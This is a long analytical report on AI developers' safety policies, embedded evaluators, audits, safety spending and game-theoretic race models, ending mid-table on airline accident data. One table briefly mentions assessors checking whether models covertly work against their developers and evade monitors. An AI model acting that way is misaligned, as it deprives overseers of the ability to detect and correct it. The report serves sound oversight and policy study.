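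Critics see the change as a retreat. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments in favour of arguments that seem reasonable to the company itself. He also thinks it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. But he acknowledges that under the earlier policy Anthropic did put its third level of safeguards into effect, and that its example led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea that later became law in California and New York.

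According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the AI Safety Index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The article doesn't give the three companies' wording or reasons, so the charge is harder to assess for them than for Anthropic. It notes that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern.

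### Is a changed policy a bad sign?

A company that doesn't intend to keep a safety promise can break it quietly or rewrite it openly. Open rewriting is better for anyone who uses safety policies as indicators, because the revised policy is closer to what the company will do. Employees, customers and legislators can also respond to the change. Raters who mark companies down every time they weaken a commitment give them a reason to break commitments quietly instead.

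A company that rewrites each promise before it becomes hard to keep will have a perfect record of compliance. An outsider could not use that record to predict how the company will behave when it has a dangerous model ready to sell.

Outsiders can observe when a developer changes its policy. Anthropic's list of revisions shows that on 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, which no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that it was concerned about large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model would add little to that danger. This explanation seems reasonable, but because Anthropic changed the standard first, nobody found out whether it would have delayed a release to meet the stricter one.

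Outsiders can also check whether a company acts on the reason it gave. Anthropic's stated reason is competition, so its promise to delay should apply again if competitors adopt strong safeguards. If they do and Anthropic never announces that its second situation has arisen, the explanation will look like an excuse. In 2024, Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well. Readers of its later system cards can judge whether the tests improved.

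Version 3.0 provides some new material for such checks. Anthropic must keep a public list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and report whether it meets them. It says it will try not to lower goals simply because it can't reach them, and it keeps old versions of the roadmap online for comparison. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, including any noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. A company that meets every goal may have set easy ones, but a report that admits missed goals would be fairly good evidence of honesty, since the admission is against the company's interest.

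A company's behaviour under pressure is better evidence than any of its documents, and a company can behave better than its documents suggest. For example, OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, after the Index's reviewers had criticised it for weakening its pledge to pause.

### Evaluators inside the company

Companies still write their own Roadmaps and Risk Reports. In September 2026 leading developers promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic made the pledge first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched it on 12 September. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Jacob Charnock and colleagues explain that such access matters because outside testers have mostly examined models through external interfaces before release, whereas many of the risks depend on how developers use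 and govern their models internally.

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR and Apollo Research test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside models as they work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out what each will do.

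| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers in training, in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including faults that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
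| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that from early December, Transluce staff will have access to a handful of OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased, and to the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. The staff will also see selected tests, a large number of transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on every request for more access. It can also ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report,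 but the uncut findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Because Transluce can't publish results about internal models, the public may learn least about the systems closest to OpenAI's next release. But Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. A list of refused requests would help raters, who have had almost no evidence about the company's openness except what the company wrote itself.

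The agreements also show how far OpenAI had kept a specific promise two months after making it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without prior approval. Mowshowitz worries that employees may be reluctant to talk anyway, because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration.

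OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. As of November, OpenAI had partly kept the promise. The terms of the 2027 assessment will show whether the first phase was a step towards employee-like access or a substitute for it.

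A more basic problem, as Mowshowitz points out, is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They will investigate how its models behave and how well it tests and monitors them, which is relevant to p and u. Outsiders will still have to rely largely on the company's word about whether it obeys its own release rules, and therefore about the size of r.

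Anthropic's version 3.0 does require the company to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer would check, for example, whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, but not whether the report's conclusions were right. A separate external review covers the reasoning in the Risk Reports. This reviewer sees a nearly uncut version, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and is free to publish criticism. However, Anthropic chooses the reviewer, and it has to arrange this review only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out a great deal. The reviewer also gets the report after Anthropic's chief executive has approved it, so the comments may come too late to affect the decision.

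Access won't be enough if evaluators lack the time to use it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days on site in total while investigating an earlier security incident at OpenAI. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that findings must influence the company's decisions, or the exercise may achieve little.

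### Auditors by agreement and by law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading American developers signed in September 2026, extends outside checking to more companies. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the signatories agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. This is close to assessing whether the systems are aligned, and auditors would need to see test results and records of internal use to do it. The Super Intelligence Force, the group of officials Trump set up to coordinate federal AI policy, wants companies to hire these auditors by 31 December 2026.

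The deadline is hard to enforce because the Accord is voluntary and the Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). If companies hire the auditors, they will presumably also pay them and negotiate what the auditors see and publish, as OpenAI did with its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its four assessments already support its commitments under the Accord. A company might therefore meet the deadline with work like Transluce's, which is valuable but narrow and doesn't cover the company's compliance with its own policies.

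Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Unlike in the voluntary schemes, a company won't be able to cancel an audit when it expects a bad result. The audits will help outsiders judge safety maturity only if auditors can compare a company's policy with its internal records and publish the breaches they find. If only the company and the state see the findings, raters will still have to rely on the company's own documents.

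## How much do developers spend on safety and on capability?

Safety maturity depends partly on funding, but developers publish much less about their budgets than about their policies. Anthropic has released some of the most detailed figures, in the documents for its planned share sale and in a blog post about how it uses its computing power. Readers can use them to estimate fairly well what the company spends on building more capable models, and much more roughly what it spends on safety. Spending is only an input to safety, and figures from one company can't show whether developers that spend more on safety have better-behaved models or fewer incidents.

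### The cost of building models

More than half of Anthropic's operating costs in 2025 went on compute, the computing power used to train and run its models. On 26 October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. It reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

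Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides the bill by use.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn (44%) | $2.38bn (27%) |
| Free access to Claude (estimate) | $0.12bn (5%) | $0.64bn (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | $1.20bn (51%) | $5.93bn (66%) |

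Anthropic disclosed the cost of serving customers and the total. Tom's Hardware estimated the rest, and treats $5.93 billion as a minimum because it used upper limits for the other two rows. On these figures, spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers slightly more than doubled. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides that compute. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own share sale, so no similar breakdown is public.

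The big technology companies spend far more. The four largest cloud companies were on course to spend over $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. Another Tom's Hardware article, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that the capital spending these companies planned after their first-quarter results totaled $725 billion, 77% more than they spent in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans again.

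The cloud companies' capital spending overlaps with what AI developers spend. Google and Amazon build data centres and rent them out, and Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon over the coming years. Adding the cloud companies' capital spending to Anthropic's compute bill would count many of the same chips twice. Capital spending also can't be divided into safety and capability costs, because that split depends on what developers run in the data centres.

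### What Anthropic says about safety

A draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which Reuters reviewed in September, gave no figure for spending on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic did tell investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the public filing has no separate line for safety either.

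Anthropic says its customers want more compute than it has, so giving chips to safety researchers means forgoing revenue. In the first half of 2026, it earned nearly $7 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. An extra dollar might earn less than this average, but the figure gives some idea of how much the company forgoes. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. This allows its directors to accept the lost revenue, but doesn't require them to spend any particular amount on safety.

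The only safety figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company recorded how it used its compute from 13 to 20 July (dates from the Israeli newspaper Globes, *אנתרופיק מציגה*). About 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work. Safety's share was 12% in the part of that research that AI itself carried out, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

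Adding these two percentages would be a mistake, because the second describes a part of the first. If AI-driven research used a quarter of research compute, for example, safety would have received 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest. Anthropic's AI agents seem to use a larger share of their compute for safety than its human-led projects do, perhaps because safety research includes many tasks that are easy to delegate, such as running tests.

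If the 6% held for the whole half-year and applied to all of the $5.93 billion, Anthropic would have spent about $360 million on compute for safety research, or 4% of its total compute bill. This estimate is uncertain because the 6% comes from a single week, which may be unusual, especially if a large training run started or finished during it. The $5.93 billion also includes internal uses that Anthropic may not count as research. Anthropic measured the 6% itself, but it plans to let embedded evaluators monitor figures like these, which would give outsiders better grounds to trust them.

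Anthropic calls its estimates conservative because it counted compute as capability when it served safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment, since some safety research relies more on people than on chips. For example, a team that reads model transcripts for a month may cost a lot in salaries but use almost no compute.

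### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made a much larger promise three years earlier, in July 2023. It said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had already secured to finding ways of aligning systems much more intelligent than people. It set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to do this work.

The team lasted less than one year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous people who knew the team's work, that its compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account.

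According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. Researchers discussed whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most in the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years without breaking its promise.

The words "secured to date" also mattered, because they fixed the amount in 2023 while the company kept growing. A developer could keep such a pledge in full while safety's share of its compute fell close to zero. Suppose it has 100 units of compute a year when it pledges 20 units to safety, which it provides at 5 a year. If its compute triples annually, safety gets 5% of the total in the first year, 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth. Such growth is realistic, since Anthropic's spending on compute more than tripled between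 2024 and 2025.

### A third of the research budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Because this is a share of the current budget, the amount rises as the company grows, which avoids the problem with OpenAI's wording. A third of Anthropic's estimated $5.93 billion for half a year would be about $2 billion, between five and six times the amount implied by the 6% figure.

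Part of that gap comes from definitions. Bengio and colleagues meant a wide range of work, including making models robust, testing them for dangerous abilities and preparing society for misuse. Anthropic's figure covers only compute and excludes work that helps capability as much as safety. The company might be a good deal closer to a third by Bengio and colleagues' standard, but it hasn't published the figures needed to check. The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities and wasn't derived from an estimate of what aligning an advanced system would cost.

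They also cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. The estimate covers the whole field, including thousands of university papers on subjects such as medical imaging, so it is weak evidence of how companies divide their budgets. The companies' own publications are better evidence. *How much of AI labs research is safety* counts these for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, using a language model to estimate from each title how likely the publication is to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The comparison favours companies that advertise their safety work, because the OpenAI and Anthropic samples are posts from the companies' websites, while Google DeepMind's comes from an index of its papers. The index probably reflects how researchers spend their time better than website posts do. Any count of publications could still overstate safety's share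 of the companies' work, because they may publish safety results freely and keep their best capability research secret.

Staff numbers are another possible measure, besides compute and papers. The Future of Life Institute asks about safety teams in its company survey. xAI didn't answer, and the institute's Index reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. This is weaker evidence than a confirmed count of zero, though xAI could easily have corrected the impression.

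Safety staffing can also change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This was his own estimate, and OpenAI might have counted many more people as safety staff.

### What counts as safety spending

All of these figures depend on how one separates safety from capability, and much of the work counts as both. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it as a way to make AI systems do what people want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained models this way and found that people preferred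 the answers of one with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI could honestly have counted that project as either alignment research or product development.

The invented budget below shows how much safety's share of spending depends on what a developer counts as safety. The developer spends $1 billion a year on research and development. The last column gives safety's share if the developer counts that row and every row above it as safety spending.

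| Work | Cost | Safety's share so far |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research with no immediate use in products | $50m | 5% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour | $30m | 8% |
| Filters that stop customers misusing the model | $60m | 14% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | $40m | 18% |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $120m | 30% |
| Training larger models and other capability research | $700m | not counted |

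A developer can report spending 5% or 30% of its budget on safety, depending on what it counts as safety work, without changing how it spends its money. A company that wants credit for its safety work will be tempted to use the larger figure, and a critic will be tempted to use the smaller one.

For predicting alignment outcomes, it makes sense to count as safety spending only what a developer spends on getting its systems to pursue the intended goals and on checking whether they do. This spending could reduce p, the chance that training goes wrong, or u, the chance that tests miss the fault. In the example, it includes the first two rows and the $120 million of training, which comes to 20%. It excludes filters and weight security, which protect against criminals and thieves, who can do harm even with a perfectly aligned model. Monitoring is harder to place, because a company can use the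 same kind of software to catch a malicious customer or a misbehaving AI agent.

This definition is still generous, since the developer would have spent much of the $120 million anyway to make a product people want to buy. Excluding that money would give a figure between 8% and 20%. Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, could work out the exact figure.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use a much stricter rule. They want companies to slow AI progress by moving compute away from capability research, so they count any work that improves capabilities at all as capability, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's looser rule counted work as capability if it served both purposes equally. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the safety share for the same week in July would probably have been below 6%. They admit that a precise definition is hard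 to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a more detailed one, but also say that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect measure. They would rather label harmless work as capability than let capability research pass as safety. That is sensible for enforcing a slowdown, but it makes a company's measured safety share closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

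Dean and Larsen also describe how an outsider could check the figures. A company would log every computing job with its owner, code and data, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals about every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 of its non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used, so readers could judge whether they were labelled correctly. An outside auditor would verify the whole disclosure. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the method could confirm a large shift away from capability research but would not reliably measure safety research, which gets only 4% of compute in their made-up example.

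A company's budget doesn't show everything it gives up for safety. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The revenue lost to such a delay may exceed a year's spending on safety research.

### How much would be enough?

Even if measured perfectly, the share of its research budget that a developer spends on safety wouldn't show whether it spends enough. Suppose a small developer spends 20% of a $100 million research budget on safety, and a large one spends 6% of $6 billion. The large developer spends $360 million on safety, compared with the small one's $20 million, but its models may be much harder to align and test.

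The amount of safety work needed doesn't grow in proportion to a developer's budget. A method for detecting deception might cost about the same to invent however much the developer spends on training. Monitoring costs rise with use. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time on its main internal platform, and software screened every action they took. More money may not solve other problems until somebody has a new idea. For the large developer, 6% of the budget would be plenty if aligning the next generation of models took $200 million of well-directed research, but a third would fall well short if it took $5 billion.

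## Does more money in AI development make unsafe systems likelier?

Extra money can pay for the research and tests that catch dangerous faults. It can also intensify a race in which developers skip those tests to finish first. In the simplest mathematical model of such races, the danger depends on how money changes the gap between the leading developers, not on the total amount. These models deal with the outcome of most concern, the release of a very powerful system that isn't adequately aligned, but they rely on assumptions about how that would happen because nobody has observed it. The available data come from older industries, where economists have compared companies' finances and ownership with accidents and lesser safety failures.

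### A race with a dangerous prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early, simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

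Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team, and let the leader take precautions s. To finish first, the second team has to take precautions below s − Δ. It would rather not cause a disaster, so it would go only just below that level. It then has two options:

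- It can overtake the leader and succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, which is worth s − Δ to it.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).

A rival gains by overtaking the leader when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader knows this, so it cuts its precautions only to s = Δ/e. If Δ is at least e, it can take full precautions.

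If the lead is 0.3, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses precautions of s = 0.8, the second team can overtake it with precautions just under 0.5. Overtaking is worth about 0.5 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it overtakes. At s = 0.6, both options are worth about 0.3, and the second team has no reason to overtake. The leader therefore settles on 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 0.4. If the enmity is 1, the second team gets nothing from the leader's success and overtakes whenever it can. The leader then has to cut its precautions to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 0.7.

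The second team never actually overtakes in this model. The danger comes from the leader, which gives up precautions to stay in front.

### Who gets the money

If money buys capability, the effect of more money is clear in the model. The table starts from the same race, with enmity fixed at 0.5.

| Effect of new spending | Lead | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
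| Second team gains 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Leader gains 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Both gain 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second team gains 0.5 and takes the lead | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Spending raises the risk when it closes the gap and lowers it when it widens the gap. The fourth row adds twice as much new capability as the second or third but leaves the risk unchanged. In this model, you can't tell how a doubling of AI investment affects the risk without knowing which developers received the money.

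Investment could also raise enmity (e). A company whose investors have staked hundreds of billions of dollars on winning will presumably mind losing more than a university laboratory would. With the lead fixed at 0.3, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the modeled chance of disaster from 0.4 to about 0.63.

The model measures capability relative to the speed a team gains by abandoning all its precautions. If skipping safety work saves a developer only a week in a two-year project, even a modest technical lead counts as a large Δ and the race is fairly safe. If safety work takes up half the project, the same lead counts as a small Δ. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take no precautions when capability hardly matters compared with risk-taking.

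In the model, a wider lead improves safety only because the leader uses it to take precautions. The leader has no better use for the lead, since winning by a large margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. A real company with a six-month lead can also launch six months early and collect the revenue. Anthropic's promise to delay when no competitor is close commits it to acting as the leader in the model does.

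### More teams and more information

The lead tends to shrink as more teams take part. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, because a larger field is more likely to contain two strong teams. Investors who fund new competitors would therefore tend to make the race more dangerous, even if none of the newcomers wins.

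Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know no one's capability, not even their own. Their formulas give the following average chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
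| 0.5 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In every row, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does one that knows a rival is right behind it. A team without this information has to choose precautions suited to an average position.

More teams don't always increase the risk. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is rarely weak. For instance, if capabilities range up to 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

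In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today, public leaderboards and rapid releases give each company a fair idea of its rivals' strength, so the last column is probably the closest to reality. Researchers disagree about whether secrecy would be safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that public information is usually less dangerous than private information, because competitors sometimes discover that one is far ahead and race less hard. The exception is a race in which a small advantage almost guarantees victory, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the highest score always wins.

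These results concern information about capability, so they give no reason to hide safety practices. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach agreements.

### How far the race model can be trusted

The model depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that there is one prize and one moment when disaster can happen, and that only the winner can cause the disaster. It also assumes that all teams have the same level of enmity toward one another, draw their capabilities independently, and correctly work out their best responses to one another. Finally, it assumes that they know exactly how much danger each cut in precautions creates.

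AI companies don't fit the race model very well. They release new products every few months, and several sell similar ones at once, so coming second still earns a lot of money. A company should therefore lose less when a rival wins than it would in a race with a single prize. But the companies' capabilities aren't independent, because they hire one another's staff and rent computing power from the same few suppliers, and this probably keeps the leads small. It's also doubtful that any developer knows how complete its own safety precautions are. A company that wrongly believes they are nearly complete will be more dangerous than the race model implies, with or without a rival.

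Figures such as 0.4 and 0.7 aren't forecasts. The useful part is the mechanism, in which a company with a careful reputation and no wish to cause harm cuts its precautions because of what a competitor might do.

### When better safety techniques backfire

In the first model, a team chooses how safe to be but can't learn how to make a given system safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets competitors learn over time. The two players are states that each want to be first to use a new military technology, such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster for both sides. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk.

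Research that makes the most powerful version of a system safer sometimes increases the danger, because competitors respond by using that version more. In a hypothetical case, a developer can release a full version of its system with a 20% chance of disaster or a restricted version with a 5% chance. It considers 20% unacceptable and releases the restricted version. Researchers then cut the full version's risk to 12%, which the developer finds tolerable, so it releases the full version and the risk rises from 5% to 12%. If the researchers had cut the full version's risk to 4%, releasing it would have reduced the danger.

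Stafford and colleagues work through a case with fairly low enmity (0.3) in which one state starts ahead. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states can hold back. They deploy only if the weaker state catches up, and then only the more cautious version. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. An improvement from 21% to 16% would therefore take the states from the safest pattern of behaviour to the most reckless one. (Where several patterns are stable, the calculation uses the least dangerous.)

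The problem is smaller between bitter rivals. They are already using their most dangerous technology, so making it safer has little further effect on their behaviour and simply reduces the harm. This slightly complicates the case for funding AI safety research, which is most likely to backfire among competitors who are otherwise being careful. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to share results once the improvement is large, or to make the less powerful version safer so that competitors prefer it. They don't conclude that safety research is bad.

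*Safety Not Guaranteed* also contradicts the simple rule that narrowing the gap between competitors raises the risk. A competitor that is behind understands the technology less well, so any version strong enough to win is more dangerous in its hands. If it badly wants to win and has a real chance, it will take that risk. Helping it catch up then gives it a safer way to compete, and the overall risk falls. If it has little chance of winning or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and helping it catch up raises the risk, as in the earlier model.

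The two papers therefore disagree about a plausible case, in which a capable developer in second place receives a large investment. For Armstrong and colleagues, the investment raises the risk by putting pressure on the leader, while for Stafford and colleagues it could reduce the risk by making the competitor less desperate. Stafford and colleagues' model has a fixed rate of progress and no budgets, so it can't show how much money would be needed. Choosing between the two answers requires knowing whether a particular developer cuts corners because it is behind or because it is close, which outsiders rarely know.

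### How much society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much they should pay to make it less dangerous. He starts from the value that US government agencies put on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

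His full model weighs the consumption people give up now against the chance of a disaster that kills everyone at the end of a period. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and further spending has diminishing returns. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The other rows in this table change one assumption at a time.

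| Assumption | Best annual spending (share of GDP) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger lies 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

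Nobody knows the right values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP, and in 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, or about $850 a year for each American. But in 33.1% of the runs the best amount was zero.

A simple rule explains the zeros. To a good approximation, spending is worthwhile only if

ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what it would be worth to remove that part of the risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the money were only a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing. The case for enormous spending therefore depends on ξ, and there is no measurement of ξ. Jones let it take any value from 0 to 0.99 with equal probability, which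 is a reasonable way to express ignorance but doesn't reduce it. If better safety techniques lead competitors to take more risks, as Stafford and colleagues fear, ξ could even be negative, a possibility his simulations leave out.

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing them, without any appeal to the distant future.

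These calculations estimate how much it would be worthwhile for society as a whole to pay. A developer that causes a catastrophe bears only a tiny part of the harm, so its own calculation will give a much lower figure. Jones calls these externalities huge and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research.

Where the money for safety research comes from also matters. According to Gilson (2026), reducing the risk requires diverting money from the AI race to safety research. In Jones's equations, however, the money comes from consumption, and AI development continues at the same speed. A dollar moved from building larger models to safety research could do more good than a dollar from taxpayers, because it would also slow the race. If the leading company gives up the dollar, though, its lead over its rivals also shrinks.

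### Airlines with thin profits

Nobody has observed enough AI races to test a race model directly. But airlines also have to decide how much to spend on safety while competing for customers, and they keep good accident records. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether an airline that made less money in one year had more accidents in the next.

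Her measure of profit was the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. Since accidents are rare, she used a Poisson model, which is designed for counts of rare events. In simplified form it is

expected accidents = flights × exp(a + b × last year's margin + controls)

The study controlled for average flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, whether it operated in Alaska, and industry-wide changes in each year. It used the previous year's profit margin, so the cost of an accident can't explain the low profit.

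Rose estimated b at −0.969, with a standard error of 0.537. If an airline's margin rose by one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points), its expected accident rate would fall by about 7.4%, for example from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. The effect is modest, and the estimate is less than two standard errors from zero, so on its own it is fairly weak evidence.

She then grouped the airlines by size. The next table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns compare each airline with its own average.

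| Airlines | Accidents, between and within airlines | Accidents, within airlines | Reported incidents, within airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
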